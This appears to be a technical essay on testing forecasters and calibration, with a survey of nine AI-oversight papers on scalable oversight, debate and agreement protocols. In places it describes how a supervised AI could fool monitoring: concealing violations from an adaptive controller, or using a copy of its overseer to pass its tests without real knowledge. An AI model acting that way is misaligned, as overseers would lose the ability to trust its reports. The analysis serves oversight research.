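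In both exams, the tester needs the full theory before the first outcome, because finding the cutoffs requires knowing what the forecasts would be along sequences that never happen, arbitrarily far into the future. A record of 10,000 code changes has only one forecast per round, all from the history that did happen. An overseer with the forecaster's code and random seed could run a frozen copy on invented histories, but would also have to invent the contexts.

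An ignorant forecaster might well pass even a nonmanipulable test. "Nonmanipulable" means that no strategy is safe on every sequence, but for any finite list of processes that might generate the outcomes, some strategy is likely to pass under all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed expert would probably fail, and they don't go as far as recommending the test.

Shmaya gives another nonmanipulable test, which needs only one number per round. In each round the forecaster gives the probability that failures will go on forever, and passes if these forecasts converge to 1 when they do and to 0 when they don't. A forecaster who doesn't know the process cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of passing. Nature can produce successes until the forecast has probably dropped below one half, insert a single failure, and repeat. Failures then go on forever, but the forecasts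 keep dropping below one half. No finite record can show whether failures will go on forever.

### Easier escapes

An ordinary record can be enough to judge a forecaster if the tester already knows something about the process. Suppose every code change has either a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, and forecasts must be one of those two numbers. A forecast counts as right if the outcome it rates as more likely occurs, and a forecaster passes by being right at least 15 times out of 20. An expert who knows the true chance for each change passes with probability 98.9%.

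If a fair coin decides which chance each change has, an ignorant forecaster is right half the time, whatever the strategy, and passes with a chance of 2.1%. That figure is an average over all the patterns the coin could produce, so for at least one pattern the chance of passing is at most 2.1%. Pomatto proves more generally that a class of processes is testable exactly when some weighted average of them is far enough from every process in the class. Here the average is a fair coin, and no allowed process resembles a fair coin for long.

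Other assumptions about the process help less. Sandroni and Shmaya show that if the order of outcomes carries no information, as with a coin of unknown bias, an infinite ordinary record is enough to prevent manipulation, but the impossibility result still holds for any finite record.

Comparing two experts also helps. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts*, a simple finite test can identify which of the two is informed without using forecasts for histories that didn't happen.

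A contract can also use an informed expert's ability to learn more. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) gives an example with two possible outcomes. The expert receives 250, predicts which outcome won't happen, and pays 600 if it does. An ignorant expert can do no better than guess at random, averaging 250 − 300 = −50. An informed expert who considers both outcomes equally likely can pay 50 for a signal that is right 75% of the time, averaging 250 − 150 − 50 = +50.

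### Betting against the forecasts

So far the question has been what a forecaster can guarantee. A tester can also have a guarantee, which limits the chance of wrongly failing correct forecasts. The tester starts with 1 unit of capital and can buy shares in each code change. A share costs the forecast $p_t$ and pays 1 if the change fails. The tester can also bet on success, at a price of $1-p_t$, but may never risk more than the current capital. Each round has three steps:

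1. The forecaster announces $p_t$.
2. The tester places a bet, using anything known so far.
3. The outcome arrives.

If the forecasts are the true probabilities, every bet is fair, and the chance that the tester's capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Ville's 1939 work. To see why it holds, suppose the tester stops betting once the capital reaches 20. Fair bets leave the average capital at 1. If the capital reaches 20 with probability $q$, the average is at least $20q$, so $q$ can't exceed 1/20.

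An overseer betting on the AI-written changes in the ten-round record might start out suspecting that all of them fail too often, but after round 4 suspect only the ones with low forecasts.

| Round | Forecast | Share of capital bet on failure | Outcome | Capital afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.6 | none | 1 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4.50 |
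| 10 | 0.6 | none | 0 | 4.50 |

In round 7, the overseer buys 3.75 shares at 0.2 each, spending 0.75. The change fails, so the capital becomes 0.75 + 3.75 = 4.50. If the forecasts are correct, the chance that the capital ever reaches 4.50 is at most 1/4.5, or 22%, so this is weak evidence against them. But if the same bet won twice more, the capital would pass 40. The guarantee holds even if the overseer changes the bets along the way and decides when to stop. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level lacks this protection, since an overseer who repeated it after every round would eventually reject even correct forecasts.

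Any statistical test can be carried out as a bet. Vovk and colleagues cite a theorem by Ville that if correct forecasts give an event a probability below 1/20, some betting strategy takes the capital above 20 whenever the event happens. Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2020) recommends reporting the result of such a bet instead of a p-value because it is easier for a wide audience to understand.

*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to *quantile* forecasts, such as a level that sales should stay below 70% of the time. A no-regret learner chooses the bets, much as the forecaster in the earlier proofs uses one to pass its tests. Low regret guarantees that the auditor will detect a lasting error in finite expected time if the error depends on features the auditor can see. On store-sales data, forecasts from the Chronos-2 model often passed audits that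 ignored such features, but bets that used promotions and Saturdays exposed errors.

What failing the test shows about the forecaster also depends on what the auditor knows. In the earlier example, half of all changes are AI-written and fail 60% of the time, while the rest fail 20% of the time. A forecaster that can't see who wrote a change is right, given what it knows, to forecast a 0.4 chance of failure. An auditor who can see the author will still build up a large gain by betting against it. Ville's inequality makes a large gain unlikely only if the forecasts are correct given everything the auditor knows, so a large gain may mean that the forecaster lacked information, not that it was badly built.

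Delays cause another problem. A faulty code change may take weeks to cause an incident, so the overseer has to place new bets before earlier ones are settled. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the results of overlapping bets no longer gives a valid test. One correction restores the guarantee by shrinking the gains, but it makes errors much harder to detect.

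*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor for deployed models that bets according to a histogram of past data. The monitor places each bet before updating the histogram, which keeps the test valid. But after a change, the new data gradually come to look normal, which weakens the signal the monitor learns from.

### Before the outcome or before the forecast

Vovk and colleagues describe two games that differ only in the order of moves. In the first, the tester bets after the forecast, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms. In the second, the defensive forecasting game, the tester bets before the forecast, and the forecaster can keep the tester's capital from ever growing. Fixing the bet before the outcome protects a truthful forecaster, but a strategic forecaster can pass because the tester in the second game must also fix the bet before the forecast.

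Suppose again that each change has a 10% or 90% chance of failing. The tester can tell which, but the forecaster can't and always says 0.5. The tester bets 80% of the capital on the likelier outcome, so a win multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. With 18 wins and 2 losses, which is typical for 20 rounds, the capital reaches about 1,570. If the tester had to announce each bet first, the forecaster could match it with a forecast of 1 or 0, as before, and no bet could win, even though the forecaster would only be copying the tester's knowledge.

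If the tester follows a public rule, an ignorant forecaster can pass even when the tester bets after seeing each forecast. Suppose a forecaster fails if the tester's capital reaches 20 within 10,000 rounds. By Ville's inequality, a forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes with probability at least 95%. This is the condition that Sandroni's theorem requires, so someone who knows the rule but nothing about the outcomes also has a strategy that passes with probability close to 95% on every sequence of outcomes.

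| When the tester fixes the bet, or a public rule for it | If the forecasts are correct | If the forecaster is ignorant but strategic |
|---|---|---|
| before the forecast | at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 | can pass, by randomizing if necessary |
| after the forecast but before the outcome | at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 | has no guarantee of passing |
| after the outcome | no protection | no protection |

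For the middle row to apply, an overseer should keep each bet and the rule behind it private until the forecast is on record, then commit to the bet before the outcome arrives.

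## Do writers who cite these guarantees for AI oversight keep outcomes and tests apart?

Judging by a small sample, writers mostly keep outcomes and tests apart. None of nine works that apply these guarantees to AI oversight treats protection against adaptive outcomes as protection against tests devised later. Six state the limits of their guarantee, and three don't discuss them.

The works in this section all use calibration, multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability or online conformal methods, either to supervise an AI system or to help people decide how far to rely on one. (Online conformal methods adjust a threshold after each error so that errors occur at a chosen rate.) Pure theory is excluded, including *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, although the UK AI Safety Institute helped fund it. This is a convenience sample, and other papers would qualify, such as *Online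 Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), which monitors prompts for safety risks.

A work "conflates" outcomes and tests if its prose presents a theorem about adaptive outcomes as evidence that the guarantee also covers later tests. It "states the limit" if it says that the tests or the tester must be fixed in advance, or if it names something a person could check or know that the guarantee doesn't cover. Otherwise it is "silent".

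### A dial that turns after every violation

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let a panel of weaker overseers restrain a stronger AI agent. At each step the agent proposes some actions and gives each a utility $U$. One of them is a harmless fallback, such as doing nothing. Every overseer scores every action, and an action's penalty $\Delta$ is the sum, over overseers, of the gap between its score and the fallback's. The agent takes the action with the highest $U-\lambda\Delta$, so a larger $\lambda$ makes it more cautious. After step $t$ the controller learns the loss $\ell_t$, a number between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for a violation), and sets

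$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target violation rate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a level of caution at which the agent always chooses the fallback. If $\lambda$ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda+\eta$, then over any $n$ steps

$$\frac1n\sum_t \ell_t\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}.$$

The bound holds because $\lambda$ never passes $\bar\lambda+\eta$. Once $\lambda$ reaches $\bar\lambda$ there are no losses, so it can only fall, and below that level it rises by at most $\eta$ per step. Summing the updates shows that the total loss is $\alpha n$ plus the overall change in $\lambda$ divided by $\eta$, so limiting $\lambda$ also limits the total loss. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\bar\lambda=10$, $\lambda_0=0$ and $\eta=0.1$, the violation rate over 10,000 steps is at most about 6%.

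This argument doesn't restrict the order of the states, so an adversary may choose them. But its only test gives every step weight 1 and checks only whether the average loss is too high. If 200 of the 10,000 steps touch payment code, the agent could commit a violation on every one of them and still have an overall violation rate of 2%. If an overseer later decides to check payment code separately, the guarantee doesn't cover that check.

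Overman and Bayati assume finitely many states and actions and a finite panel of fixed scoring functions, but their proof needs less. They show that if no action beats the fallback by more than $B$ in utility, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$, then $\lambda=B/\kappa$ is enough to prevent losses. The same argument would work if the panel changed from step to step, as long as both bounds still held. The people who judge violations could also tighten their standards over time, provided that the panel scores whatever now counts as harmful far enough from the fallback. But they can't rejudge old steps by the new standard, because the controller never received those losses.

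The controller must also receive reports of violations. If reports can be up to $D$ steps late, the bound grows by $D/n$, which is five percentage points for a delay of 500 steps in a run of 10,000. Random reporting errors have little effect if they average out. But an agent that conceals its violations causes errors in one direction, and the bound then gives no useful limit on undetected violations.

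Overman and Bayati do not discuss checks chosen later. The closest they come is a warning that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, but this concerns rare events, not when somebody chooses the check. In their prose, they claim no more than the theorem does, which is robustness to adversarial states.

### A model and a person who talk until they agree

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), the person exchanges predictions with the model instead of only reading a finished record. For example, a model and a reviewer might both assess a code change. The model gives a probability of failure, the reviewer responds with another, and they take turns revising until the two numbers are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. They learn the outcome only after the exchange ends.

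The model is *conversation calibrated* if its forecasts are right on average whenever it forecasts $v$ in a given round of the conversation and the reviewer has just given $v'$. Each combination of round, $v$ and $v'$ defines a forecast-dependent test, with the reviewer's last number as part of the context. The reviewer may choose that number for any reason, because the model receives it before making its next forecast. An algorithm can therefore make any model approximately conversation calibrated against any conversation partner.

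Agreement takes more. The reviewer has to be conversation calibrated as well, and the reason shows how the theorem works. Consider the $n$ changes on which the reviewer has just said $p'$ and the model replies $p$. If the model is calibrated on them, their outcomes average $p$, and so

$$\sum (p'-y)^2-\sum (p-y)^2=n\,(p'-p)^2 .$$

Each reply therefore lowers the squared error by the square of the disagreement. If the model and the reviewer still disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ on more than a fraction $\delta$ of all changes, one more message lowers the average squared error by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. That error starts at 1 or less, so this can happen at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times. For agreement within 0.1 on 90% of changes, the limit is 1,000 messages. If the two exchange only the action they would take, the limit is $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$, or 100, with $\varepsilon$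 now measured in utility. If the reviewer answers 0.9 to everything, the model's own calibration still holds, but the argument fails because only the model's replies are then guaranteed to lower the error.

Collina and colleagues say explicitly that they require forecasts to be unbiased given the two latest numbers, but not given the whole conversation. With forecasts in tenths, there are 121 such pairs per message, while a conversation of six messages can go 1.8 million ways. The weaker requirement therefore involves far fewer cases, but it can miss bias that depends on earlier messages. Suppose the reviewer says 0.4 and the model replies 0.2 on 100 changes, of which 20 fail. The model meets the requirement. But the reviewer might have opened at 0.9 on 25 of those changes, of which 14 failed, and lower on the other 75, of which 6 failed. An overseer who sorts the record by opening number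 will then find forecasts of 20% where 56% of changes failed, which the theorems allow.

### A debate in which the tester sees the forecast

In AI debate, two AI systems argue and a human judges the result. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. For example, suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find the factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the candidates for its smallest factor into ten ranges, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, and the opponent can't tell which.

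Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, still splits the question. The estimator, Bob, only has to give probabilities for her subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's number for it is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0). Her reward is proportional to

$$\text{her verdict}\times(\text{answer}-\text{Bob's forecast}),$$

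where the answer comes from Bob's own later estimates or, in the last round, from human judgment. This is exactly the bias on a test, with Alice as the tester. If all ten ranges look alike to her, Bob can say 0.9 for each. Whichever one she picks and calls too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, for an average of zero.

The paper's proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, with Alice as the distinguisher. Her tests can depend on the context, the answer and Bob's whole announced distribution. Tests that change discontinuously with the announced odds defeat every forecaster in the online game, but they cause no problem here because the questions come from a fixed distribution and have fixed correct answers.

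Under the theorem, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her reward down, but Alice can't change her strategy once Bob exists. Her earlier moves decide which subclaims come up later, so nobody knows which cases Bob must be good at until her strategy is settled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this limit correctly, writing that the construction "works only once Alice is fixed". They also give engineers a useful way to address it, recommending several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice.

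The prose is more generous about cost. It says that Bob needs effort "comparable" to Alice's, but his circuit has size of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

for $q$ subclaims per step, $d$ levels, inputs of length $n$ and an error of $\eta$ in the rewards, and it may consult Alice's strategy at every gate. The error has to be small compared with the honest prover's guaranteed reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the main answer can react to small errors in the subclaims. One of their examples, a claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do, has $\rho=4$. With five subclaims, three levels and $\rho=4$, an equilibrium guarantee that Alice is right at least 90% of the time gives Bob a circuit of about $2\times10^{14}\,n$ gates, leaving out constants. That is an upper limit, and trained networks might do far better. Nor could anyone run the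 construction itself, because each of its steps consults the true answers. It proves only that such a Bob exists. (An earlier version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, since corrected.)

### People who react to what they are shown

A reviewer who sees "5% risk" may look less carefully than one who sees no number. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) builds this reaction into its model. For each case, the system chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. A learned model predicts the result of each combination of these choices in every context. The designer can then choose any measure of error and any penalty for asking, from a family fixed in advance, and get a policy without retraining.

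For this to work, the predicted average loss has to match the real one both for a class of policies that the designer prescribes and for the policies that the learned model recommends. The tests on the recommended policies therefore depend on the finished forecaster. As in the code-access construction of Dwork and colleagues, an auditor checks successive drafts of the forecaster. Each audit uses fresh data, so a draft can't look good just because earlier audits fitted it to the same data.

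If both matches hold to within $\varepsilon$, the recommended policy loses at most $2\varepsilon+\ln|A|/\tau$ more than the best policy in the prescribed class. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy favours the action that looks best. For 20 actions, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\tau=100$, the bound is about 0.07.

A company may choose its cost after training, much as an overseer may pick the worst test on a list. But the theorem allows outcomes to change much less than the online results do. People may respond differently to different displays, but the pattern of responses must stay fixed. If reviewers gradually learn to distrust the system, the old data no longer describe them. The old data must also contain every action often enough. If each of 20 actions came up 5% of the time, the bound on the sample size for one audit contains a factor of a million at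 $\varepsilon=0.02$.

Gao and colleagues are careful to say that they need agreement only for the tested policies and do not need to recover the true distribution of outcomes.

### The other five

The 2026 ICML tutorial by Collina and colleagues has a slide headed "Calibration Instills Trust in Predictions". The tutorial qualifies this claim two slides later. The result compares only policies that use the forecast, so it doesn't apply to a decision maker who has other observations.

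Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, ask when two parties who see different features can do as well as the best model that sees everything. An adaptive adversary may choose both cases and outcomes, but each party's class of models and the joint class are fixed. The main condition is that whenever some joint model beats a constant forecast, some model available to one party alone does too. They explain what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose each party sees one random bit, and a change fails exactly when the bits differ. Both parties forecast 0.5, agree at once, and pass every test that either could compute. Anybody who later sees both bits can write a test on which the forecasts have an average bias of 0.5.

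Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use such outside knowledge. They group cases that no model in a chosen class can tell apart, then ask whether a human expert can. Suppose half of the changes in one group fail, and a reviewer predicts which ones with 70% accuracy. The covariance between the reviewer's verdict and the outcome is 0.1, and their theorem shows that using the verdict lowers the squared error by at least $4\times0.1^2=0.04$, from 0.25 to 0.21. The method depends on forecasts that pass every test in the class but fail one outside it. The paper explicitly leaves aside settings where predictions affect the outcome.

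Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a hidden card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise. The researchers used data from one set of players to recalibrate the AI separately for each band of player confidence, then tried the recalibrated AI on other players. The rate of optimal guesses rose by an estimated 0.02. The evidence for a rise was strong where the first guess had been right and weak where it had been wrong. Players state their first confidence before they see the AI's, so it can't depend on the AI's and is ordinary context. The paper doesn't discuss other tests.

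The introduction to *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) overstates what calibration guarantees, but the paper does not confuse adaptive outcomes with adaptive tests. Feng and Tang write that calibration "provides a guarantee that predictions are trustworthy", and then study a designer who wants to steer the person relying on those predictions. Suppose a company skips standby for a change whenever the forecast chance of failure is 9% or less, and the designer wants it to skip standby for every change. Of 1,000 changes, 80 will fail, and the designer knows which. Forecasting 8% for all of them is perfectly calibrated but hides which ones will fail. If 110 were going to fail, forecasting 9% for all of them would still lead the company to skip standby every time, with a calibration error of only 0.02.

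### The count

| Work | What may adapt | What is fixed | What the prose claims | Does it go further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overman and Bayati | states, even adversarially | overseers, loss, harmless fallback | violations stay near the target rate | no; silent on later tests |
| Collina and colleagues on agreement | cases, outcomes, the other party's replies | tests on the two latest numbers | calibration against anyone; agreement if both are calibrated | no; states the limit |
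| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Alice's verdicts, which may use Bob's forecast | Alice's strategy, distribution of questions, true answers | Bob can hold his own on average at comparable effort | only on cost; states the limit |
| Gao and colleagues | people's answers, through what they see | pattern of responses, policies, losses | near-best policies without retraining | no; states the limit |
| Collina and colleagues, tutorial | cases and outcomes | the set of tests | forecasts share the useful properties of true probabilities | no; states the limit |
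| Collina and colleagues on collaboration | cases and outcomes | each party's models, the joint class | accuracy of the best joint model, under a condition | no; states the limit |
| Alur and colleagues | nothing | class of models, distribution of cases | experts can add what no model in the class has | no; states the limit |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | nothing | bands of the player's first confidence | recalibration makes the AI more useful | no; silent on later tests |
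| Feng and Tang | the forecaster, to suit its designer | error budget, distribution of events | calibration makes forecasts trustworthy | yes, but not about adaptation; silent on later tests |

None of the nine works conflates adaptive outcomes with adaptive tests. Six state the limit of the guarantees, and three do not mention it. These counts describe only the nine works, not the field, and three of the six that state the limit come from overlapping teams of authors. All nine are research papers or teaching slides by specialists, who are the people least likely to make the mistake. The sample has no forum posts, company announcements or policy papers, where looser wording seems more likely. The survey by Gopalan and Hu covers definitions of calibration and algorithms for achieving it, not how writers on oversight use them.

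### Could a rich enough class settle the matter?

A writer accused of mixing up outcomes and tests can reasonably reply that the distinction makes no difference if the list contains every test the overseer could run, because the overseer may pick from the list adaptively.

The reply is strongest when the overseer is an AI model. If its weights, prompt and random seed are fixed, its behaviour is a fixed rule, however spontaneous its questions look. Showing it the record so far and using whatever weight it gives the current round is then a single test. The tutorial allows tests of this kind by including functions of "a history of interaction with an interlocutor" among its groups. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do much the same in their proof, where the tests are all small circuits that can consult one fixed Alice.

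Running such a test doesn't take much computation either. If the overseer's weight depends on the forecast, the forecaster can search for a change of sign by repeated halving, as in defensive forecasting. With forecasts in whole percentage points, that takes about nine runs of the overseer per round instead of 101.

But this covers only an overseer who sets each round's weight during play. If the overseer instead writes a test after reading the finished record, the list must include every test it might write, and such a rich class requires more data and computing. The tutorial has the same problem with conversations. Conditioning on everything said so far produces "way too many events", so it conditions on adjacent messages instead.

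The number of samples needed for full multicalibration rises steeply with the number of possible outcomes. According to the tutorial, achieving it to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3}$ samples for yes-or-no outcomes and $1/\varepsilon^{k+1}$ for $k$ classes. The safety monitor in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* sorts prompts into 14 classes, one safe and 13 risky. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, full multicalibration for such a monitor would take around $10^{15}$ samples.

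The tutorial reduces the number of samples needed by testing only what matters for the decision at hand. If the monitor can allow a prompt, block it or pass it to a person, then three actions and 14 classes make 42 tests, and the usual $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rule requires fewer than 400 samples. This is sensible engineering, but it runs counter to the defence because it drops the tests that nobody needs today, and an overseer with a new question next month may want one of those.

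Freezing the overseer also creates problems. When a company improves its overseer's prompt, it creates a new test, which joins late and starts with whatever bias has already built up. A human overseer can't be frozen at all. The forecaster must also be able to run the overseer to correct for it. If the forecaster is the AI system under supervision, the company has to give that system a working copy of its overseer, and the system can then use the copy to pass the overseer's test without knowing anything about the cases.
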